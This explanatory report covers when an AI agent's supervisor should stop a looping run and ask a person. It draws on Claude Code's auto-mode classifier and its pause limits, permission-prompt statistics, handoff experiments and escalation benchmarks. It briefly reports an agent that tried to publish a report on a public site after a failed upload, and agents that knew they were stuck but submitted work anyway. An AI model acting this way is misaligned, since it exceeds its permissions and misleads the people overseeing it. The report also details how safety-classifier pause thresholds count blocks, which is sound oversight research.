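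The harm from side effects is harder to estimate. The supervisor can restore an earlier version of a file, but it can't take back an email or an order. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* used Claude to classify actions taken through Anthropic's public API, and only 0.8% were classified as irreversible. But an agent that took ten actions a round, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, would take at least one irreversible action in 80% of 20-round runs. The 0.8% figure is an average across many kinds of agents, and the rate for an agent that only edits code will be well below it.

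Repeated failure can also lead an agent to try riskier approaches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A safety check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

A sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections an agent can reach, weakens this argument. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, trusts such fixed restrictions much more than safeguards that depend on a model's judgement, because a model may decide differently the next time. If the shop's agent works on a copy of the site and can't contact anyone, twenty wasted rounds cost money but do little other harm.

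### Claude Code's pause after repeated refusals

Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to a person after repeated trouble. It has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. A second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to proceed.

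According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode pauses after it blocks actions three times in a row or twenty times in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count. The total count runs for the whole session and resets only when it reaches twenty and triggers a pause. Users can't change either limit.

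An agent that alternates between blocked and allowed actions never has three blocks in a row, but its total eventually reaches twenty. The total also reaches twenty in long sessions where nothing is wrong. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the actions it reviewed, at random, three blocks in a row would occur about once in a million actions, while the total would reach twenty about every 2,000 actions.

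The rule counts refused actions, not failed corrections. Auto mode doesn't send ordinary file edits in the project folder to the classifier, so the shop's agent could keep adding and removing its cache without triggering a pause. But the reasoning behind the rule is similar. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. A person has that context, and more attempts won't produce it.

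The pause also requires a way to prompt someone. Without one, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions rely on them, so an owner who wants to make certain decisions personally has to say so. For actions such as publishing code, Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends a settings rule that always forces a prompt, because a request made in conversation can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long transcript.

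### Wikipedia's three-revert rule

Wikipedia's edit warring policy is a closer precedent for a supervisor that counts returned findings, because it limits the number of reversals. An editor must not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. A revert is an edit that undoes another editor's work, in whole or in part, and it counts even if each one concerns different material. An editor who makes a fourth will usually be blocked for a day, even if their edits were right. The editors are supposed to stop, discuss and, if they can't agree, bring in someone from outside the dispute.

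The rule can be applied without judging the content, and a supervisor needs a rule like that. It can't tell whether speed or fresh prices matter more, but it can count how often the agent has switched between them. In the shop's run, the agent removes the cache before round 6, restores it before round 7 and removes it again before round 8. Those are three reversals, so the same limit would forbid the agent to restore the cache a second time.

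The comparison with Wikipedia is inexact because Wikipedia exempts editors who undo their own work, which is what the shop's agent does. Editors can also settle a dispute by discussing it, but the shop's conflict is between two requirements, so the question has to go to the owner.

Some of the details also carry over. Reverts from several accounts count together if one person controls them, and a supervisor should likewise keep its count when it restarts the agent or changes the model. Reverting vandalism or libellous claims about living people is exempt, and a supervisor could similarly restore a safe version at any time if a new one exposed customers' data. Administrators can step in before an editor reaches the limit, and on disputed topics they may permit only one revert. A shop could be equally strict about changes to its payment page. The policy is a precedent for the form of such a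 rule, but it isn't evidence that three is the right number for software agents.

### People approve without reading

Asking a human is pointless if the person clicks "yes" without reading, and Anthropic's figures suggest that many people do. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

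Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that auto mode had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

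The company that makes auto mode published these figures in the article announcing that mode as the default, so they warrant some caution. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The high approval rate is also partly justified, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Even so, only a large bias could explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

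But people respond differently to different kinds of question. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A rejection doesn't prove that the user read the plan carefully, and some may be requests for small changes, since the button reads "No, keep planning". Still, the rejections show that people don't approve everything by reflex. And a person can't answer the shop's question, whether to give up speed or fresh prices, by clicking "yes".

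The decline over a session is also a reason to ask rarely. Every false alarm uses up attention that the person will need later for a real conflict. A supervisor that asks only after a finding has returned despite a good correction will ask any one person far fewer than 50 questions a day.

### Interruptions cost more than rounds

A round of automated steering takes minutes of computing, while a question interrupts someone's work. People use agents to avoid such interruptions. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explains that constant approval requests prevent you from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes than others, although the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

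Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The objection is strong against such a requirement, but much weaker against asking one question when a run is probably stuck. Experienced users seem to make the same distinction. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

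Those users chose their timing, which a person who receives a question can't do. The threshold worked out earlier already includes a weight for interruptions, so an owner who hates them can raise that weight and get fewer questions.

### Nobody may be there to answer

Many loops run at night because nobody is there. If the shop's supervisor pauses at two in the morning to ask the owner, who wakes at nine, the job loses seven hours. If the loop was slow rather than stuck, it might have finished in that time.

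Whether that is a real loss depends on how likely the loop was to finish. In round 7 the supervisor estimated an 87% chance of thrashing. At five minutes a round, the loop could run 84 more rounds in seven hours. If the transcript grows by 5,000 tokens a round, as in the earlier example, those rounds would use almost 18 million tokens, probably without making progress. Pausing uses no tokens. By the same estimate, there is a 13% chance that it delays a loop that would have progressed, which may be acceptable for a product page but not for an urgent repair.

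The owner can avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance. An instruction such as "if speed and current prices conflict, keep the prices current" lets the supervisor correct the agent without asking. This works only for conflicts that somebody foresaw. For other conflicts, a supervisor with no one to ask can let the agent continue in a copy of the project, still under the hard limit, and ask in the morning.

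### The human may know less than the agent

The shop's owner may never have written code, and an answer from someone who doesn't understand the problem can be worse than no answer. In Anthropic's experiment, even professional testers were much worse than a model at spotting a dangerous command.

So the supervisor should put technical questions, such as whether the cache is well designed, to a stronger model or an engineer, and ask the owner only about priorities, permissions and facts about the business. The owner can say whether ten-minute-old prices are acceptable without understanding caching. The owner may still choose badly, but has the authority to choose and can change the decision later.

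People often know something that the agent doesn't. When users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. Claude classified the reasons, and users who interrupt probably do so because they have something to add, so the share supplying context or a correction would be lower among people a supervisor chose to ask.

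### Better models may free themselves

Many of the loops in earlier sections involved small or old models. A stronger model may notice that it is looping, find a page design that meets both requirements, or ask for help before anyone has to stop it. If so, a supervisor with a low threshold for stopping would interrupt people over problems that the model was about to handle itself.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex goals, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to values from Anthropic's chart given by Cosmic, a software vendor. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be asking at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary.

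However, a better model can't make an impossible goal possible. In Li's trial, the agent worked out by about the fifth try that it couldn't reach 100, but it still needed somebody to change the goal or remove the delay. As models improve, the supervisor should need to ask less often, and a larger share of the runs that still get stuck should contain a real conflict. Suppose 30 of 100 thrashing runs contain a real conflict, and a better model resolves 60 of the other 70 without help. The supervisor then faces 40 stuck runs instead of 100, and the owner has something to decide in 30 of them, which raises the share from 30% to 75%.

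An agent that asks a question unprompted also needs someone to receive it. In a correction loop, the question may go to an evaluator that has only the pass-or-fail result of the check.

### When to ask, abandon or continue

Asking pays when the answer is likely to rescue something worth more than the interruption. Let v be the value of a finished task, k the cost of finishing it after an answer, q the chance that an answer leads to an acceptable result, and h the cost of the interruption. If the loop would otherwise end with nothing, asking is worthwhile when

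q · (v − k) > h.

Suppose the product page is worth 200 minutes of the owner's time, finishing it would take the equivalent of 20, and an answer has a 60% chance of leading to a good page. Asking is worth 108 minutes on average and takes 10. For a cosmetic change worth 10 minutes that takes 5 to finish, with the same 60% chance, the expected gain is 3 minutes. That is less than the 10 minutes it takes to ask, so the supervisor should abandon the task and record why.

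| Decision | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Ask | The same findings return after a correction that named them all |
| Ask | The agent needs a permission, or a preference that nobody has written down |
| Ask | The next step would be hard to undo, or the agent has found an error in the check |
| Abandon | The task is worth less than the interruption |
| Abandon | There is evidence that the goal is out of reach, and the owner has already refused to change it |
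| Continue | Findings are still closing and staying closed |
| Continue | The supervisor has an untried response with a fair chance of working |
| Continue | Nobody can answer yet, rounds are cheap, and a sandbox contains the side effects |

These conditions can conflict. An agent that is steadily closing findings may still be about to email every customer, and the supervisor should ask about the email regardless of the trend. In the shop's thrashing run, the conditions conflict less. In round 6, the supervisor still has a response to try, the correction that names both speed and prices. If either finding is back in round 7, the supervisor should ask the owner.

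## Handing the decision over and resuming the work

Suppose the shop's supervisor sends the correction that names both speed and prices after rounds 6 and 7. It fails both times, and the supervisor turns to the owner after round 8. The owner could answer "May prices be up to 60 seconds old?" from a phone. If the supervisor instead reported only "The agent is stuck after 8 rounds", that would be true, but the owner could do little except open the log. The supervisor therefore has to work out what to ask before it contacts anyone.

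### Stopping and saving the state

The supervisor should stop the loop between steps. Agentic AI Wiki's *Interruption, Steering & Handoff*, a design guide that presents no data, recommends saving a checkpoint after every step, so that stopping loses at most the current step's work. If the agent is halfway through something irreversible, it should finish that step or roll it back before it receives new instructions.

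The saved state should include the files, the findings from each round, the corrections, and the reasons for earlier decisions. The files alone are a poor record. After round 8, the shop's page has no cache, and nothing in the code shows that the agent has twice added one and removed it.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how a poor record of earlier work affects the agent that takes over. They had a Qwen model start on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at set points, such as after its first test result, which produced 181 unfinished jobs. A second agent took over each job from the same files, with or without a record of the earlier work. The table gives the results when the second agent also used Qwen. Events are the agent's actions and their results, and the figures for events and tokens are medians.

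| What the second agent received | Events | Tokens read | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Files and a free-form summary | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Files and a structured note | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

A record also saved work when two other models served as the second agent. The effect on the share of tasks solved was smaller, and for the two kinds of notes in this table it could be due to chance. Agents given only the files needed the most events when the first agent had already failed a test and attempted a repair, and a thrashing loop is always past that point.

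The structured note lists the changed files, the last test and its result, what is still uncertain, what to verify, and what may need rolling back. It added about 3,000 characters to the second agent's first prompt, while the full log added about 80,000. The experiment used only models, but a person who opens the log also has to work out what happened. KC and Budathoki told the second agent to treat the notes as evidence to check. This is sensible because a summary can leave out something important or get it wrong.

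### Finding the question

The slow page and the page with old prices tie as the best version, so the supervisor should keep the one that would do less harm if published by mistake. That is probably the slow page, since the shop may have to honor a wrong price. The supervisor should also save the other page in case the owner prefers it.

The findings alternate between speed and prices. The supervisor looks up the requirement behind each finding and measures what keeps the page from meeting both, in this case the slow database query. It can then look for a small change to either requirement that would make an acceptable page possible.

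### The request for the shop's owner

The supervisor could send this message:

> May prices on the product page be up to 60 seconds old?
>
> The page has to load within 0.2 seconds and show prices straight from the database, but the database takes 0.5 seconds to respond. Please reply with a letter:
>
> A. Allow prices up to 60 seconds old. The page loads in 0.1 seconds. After you change a price, customers may see the old one for up to a minute, and you may have to honour it.
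>
> B. Keep every price current and accept a page that loads in 0.6 seconds.
>
> C. Show the page in 0.1 seconds and let current prices appear half a second later. Customers briefly see products without prices.
>
> D. Something else, such as a different time limit or a faster database.
>
> The recommended option is A. You changed 12 prices in the past 30 days, so customers could have seen an old price for at most 12 minutes in total.
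>
> If you don't answer, the live page stays as it is and the agent works on the contact page. You will get one reminder, at 9 a.m. tomorrow.
>
> The problem "page too slow" came back in rounds 6 and 8, and "prices out of date" came back in round 7. Two corrections that named both requirements did not help. The version kept is from round 8, with current prices and a slow page. The fast version from round 7 is also available.

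The question comes first because the owner may read no further. Each option describes something the owner or customers will notice, and the word "cache" doesn't appear. The supervisor should use measured load times and label any that are estimates.

A recommendation can also do harm, because people who approve permission prompts by habit may accept it the same way. Asking them to answer with a letter instead of "yes" makes this slightly harder. The supervisor should recommend an option only when it has evidence, which here is the recorded number of price changes. Without that record, it would have no basis for ranking speed above fresh prices.

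### Decisions, information, permission and takeovers

A supervisor may need other things from a person besides a decision.

| Request | Example from the shop | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | May prices be up to 60 seconds old? | Make it a requirement |
| Missing information | Which of the two price lists is current? | Add the fact to the project's notes |
| Permission | May the agent restart the live database tonight? | Allow that action once |
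| Takeover | Please change this setting in your hosting account | Reread everything before continuing |

If the supervisor asks the owner for the wrong thing, the answer may be useless. For example, the owner may well agree to a request to add a cache, but that doesn't settle how old a price is allowed to be, so the check will report "prices out of date" again in the next round.

A takeover makes sense when the person can make a change faster than they can explain it. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects. When the result was wrong, the developers either gave the agent new instructions or fixed the code themselves. They fixed it themselves when the change was simple or when they expected more prompting to be inefficient. The shop's owner can't fix code, so a takeover there would mean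 calling an engineer.

Some tools let a person redirect a run without doing the work themselves. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, which lets people edit an agent's messages and reset a failed run.

### How well agents ask

The agent could write the request itself, but agents often miss the gaps they need to ask about. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five such gaps into each of 300 tasks, half involving software and half SQL database queries. Missing facts made up 42% of the gaps, ambiguous requests 36% and contradictions 22%. The agent could question a simulated human, which answered questions about the gaps and replied "irrelevant question" to any others.

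In the table, "found" is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, "relevant" is the share of its questions that concerned a gap, and "solved" is the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | SQL: found | SQL: relevant | SQL: solved | Software: found | Software: relevant | Software: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 5.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 2.0% |
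| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 17.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 39.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 9.4% |

With all the information supplied in advance, the same models solved 86–91% of the SQL tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks. The drop looks steep partly because an agent must fill every gap to solve a task. If it has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in 14% of attempts. The models date from early 2026. A real person might also have understood a vague question or asked what the agent meant.

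An agent that notices it is stuck doesn't always ask for help. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues class as alignment failures by Claude, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This is a good reason for the supervisor, rather than the agent, to write the request. The supervisor can detect from the findings that two requirements alternate, whether or not the agent has noticed.

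A supervisor could have a model search the requirements for contradictions before the loop starts, since some are visible by then. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could look at the database and 11% when it had only the text, but the drop was smallest for contradictions. The search wouldn't have revealed the shop's conflict, which depends on how long the query takes.

### How people follow long runs

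A request also has to make sense to someone who hasn't been watching. While their agents worked, developers in Park and colleagues' study switched between following the output and doing something else, such as planning another task or watching YouTube.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task. In the same survey, 65% wanted an agent to pause before changing critical code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones.

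The developers differed widely in how much freedom they gave their agents. Differences between people explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work only 2%, so a supervisor should let each owner set the threshold for asking. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspected changes line by line were less likely to approve certain risky actions without a close look. They suggest that something concrete to check may help, which would be a reason to include measurements in the request. These are self-reports, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

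Better displays can help people who do need the log. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shows each agent's activity as a timeline, with separate views for files, commands and messages. In a controlled study, eight participants each studied one recorded run in AgentGUI and another in the existing Hermes Dashboard. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how long the agent had spent on a step. Half the participants started with AgentGUI.

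They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38% less time (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% accounts for part of that gap. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

The study was small, and it tested how quickly people found facts in a finished run, with hints about where to look, not how well they steered a live agent. Even so, at these speeds, looking up five facts would take about 12 minutes in the dashboard and 7.5 in AgentGUI, so the request should contain the facts the owner needs.

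AgentGUI can also have a model audit the work and send the agent back to finish it. In 50 runs with each of four small models, one audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 92% to 98% for the 9-billion-parameter one. No comparison group got a second attempt without an audit, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

### Resuming after the answer

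If the owner chooses A, the supervisor should write "prices may be up to 60 seconds old" into the project's requirements, with the date and the owner's name. An answer that exists only in the conversation can easily disappear. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Some of the developers that Park and colleagues observed kept such guidance in files that their agents read at the start of later tasks.

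Both the agent and the check need the new requirement. The old check compares each price with the database at that moment, so it will still mark a 30-second-old price as wrong. Unless someone changes the check, the loop will return to a question the owner has settled. The new check could change a test product's price, wait 60 seconds and then load the page.

The agent should also reread the files before it edits anything. The Agentic AI Wiki warns that an agent that continues from its own memory may undo what a person has just fixed. *Do Not Restart* (2026) divides a resumed task into progress to preserve and work to finish, and counts a choice the user has confirmed as progress, even if no file has changed yet. In the shop, the agent must keep the five repairs from the early rounds as well as the 60-second rule.

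Next, the supervisor resets its estimate of thrashing, its patience window and its count of responses to the two findings, because the old values describe a task that no longer exists. If the estimate stayed at 98%, a round that closed the last finding would lower it only to about 85%, and the supervisor would interrupt the owner again. The supervisor should not reset the hard limit on rounds, but the owner may grant more.

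Finally, the supervisor tests whether the settled findings stay closed. The result depends on the age of the cache, so the test should load the page just before and just after the cache expires at 60 seconds. If the server rebuilds the cache only when a customer asks for the page, the first customer after it expires waits 0.6 seconds, and "page too slow" returns. If either finding returns, the supervisor should first confirm that the check uses the new rule, then treat the return as a new fault instead of asking the owner the same question again.

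### Unattended runs

If the request goes out at night, the supervisor should pause work on the product page, keep the saved state, and move the agent to work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could work on the contact page if it shows no prices, but not on another page with prices, because the owner's choice would affect that page too.

The agent could also build options A and C in separate copies of the site, within the hard limit. The owner would then wake up to two working pages instead of two descriptions. At least one page would go unused, but building it would have taken computing time and none of the owner's.

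Silence shouldn't count as consent to anything irreversible. The default in the example leaves the live page alone, so the owner loses nothing by sleeping through the request. "If you don't answer, the agent will publish option A" would be worse, even though the shop could remove the page later, because a customer might already have bought something at an old price. If several tasks are waiting, one message in the morning with the most urgent question at the top is easier to handle than six during the night.

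Before the run, owners can set defaults for who receives the agent's requests, how long the agent waits for an answer, and whom it asks next. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing their agents during configuration and planning, which is a convenient time to set these defaults.

### Measuring an escalation policy

An escalation policy is the set of rules a supervisor uses to decide when to ask a human. Five measures cover most of what an owner would want to know about it.

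| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Needless requests | Requests in runs that would have finished anyway, divided by all requests |
| Thrashing runs caught | Thrashing runs with a request, divided by all thrashing runs |
| Rounds wasted | Rounds between the last lasting gain and the request |
| Time to answer | Time from request to reply, with unanswered requests counted separately |
| Success after resuming | Resumed runs that pass the check with the settled findings still closed, divided by all resumed runs |

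In the shop's run, the agent made its last gain that lasted in round 4, but the supervisor didn't ask a human until after round 8, so the loop wasted four rounds. To find out which requests were unnecessary, the supervisor has to let copies of some paused runs continue, as it did when calibrating its estimates.

The first two measures trade off against each other. A supervisor can avoid all needless requests by never asking, or catch every thrashing run by always asking. Trinh and colleagues combine relevance and coverage into one score by taking their harmonic mean, which lowers the score of an agent that asks too many questions. An agent that finds four of five gaps but needs 50 questions to do it scores only 14.5%.

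A score like this doesn't account for how much time each mistake wastes. Suppose 20 of 200 runs thrash, a needless request wastes 10 minutes, and an unnoticed thrashing run wastes 50, as before. The score's inputs here are the share of requests that were justified and the share of thrashing runs caught.

| Policy | Requests | Thrashing runs caught | Needless requests | Combined score | Cost in minutes |
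|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 12 | 12 | 0% | 75% | 400 |
| Moderate | 24 | 16 | 33% | 73% | 280 |
| Eager | 60 | 20 | 67% | 50% | 400 |

The reluctant policy has the best score, but the moderate one costs least, so the shop should compare policies by cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, choosing the threshold with the lowest cost on one set of cases and testing it on another. A human review there costs about 64% as much as a missed error, so a review is worthwhile only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The shop's one-time threshold was 17%, because its costs differ. Small samples also make the comparison uncertain. If a policy catches 16 of 20 thrashing runs, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

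The success rate after resuming can be misleadingly high if some jobs were already solved when they were interrupted. In the experiment by KC and Budathoki, this was true of 61 of the 181 jobs, so the second agent only had to avoid breaking them. Among the 110 that still needed work, agents with only the files completed 14–24%, depending on the model, and those with the most helpful record completed 24–28%. The shop should likewise separate runs that were complete when the supervisor stopped them from those that weren't. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) scores a resumed task on whether the new agent recovers the relevant evidence and whether it meets the explicit requirements. These scores can show whether a run failed because information was lost in the handover or because the new agent had the information and still did the work badly.

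The shop has to repeat these measurements when it changes the model that decides when to ask a human. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared how sure different models have to be before they act on their own. The implied thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of a small and a large Qwen3.5 model by 25. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions, so the gaps may be different for agents that write code.
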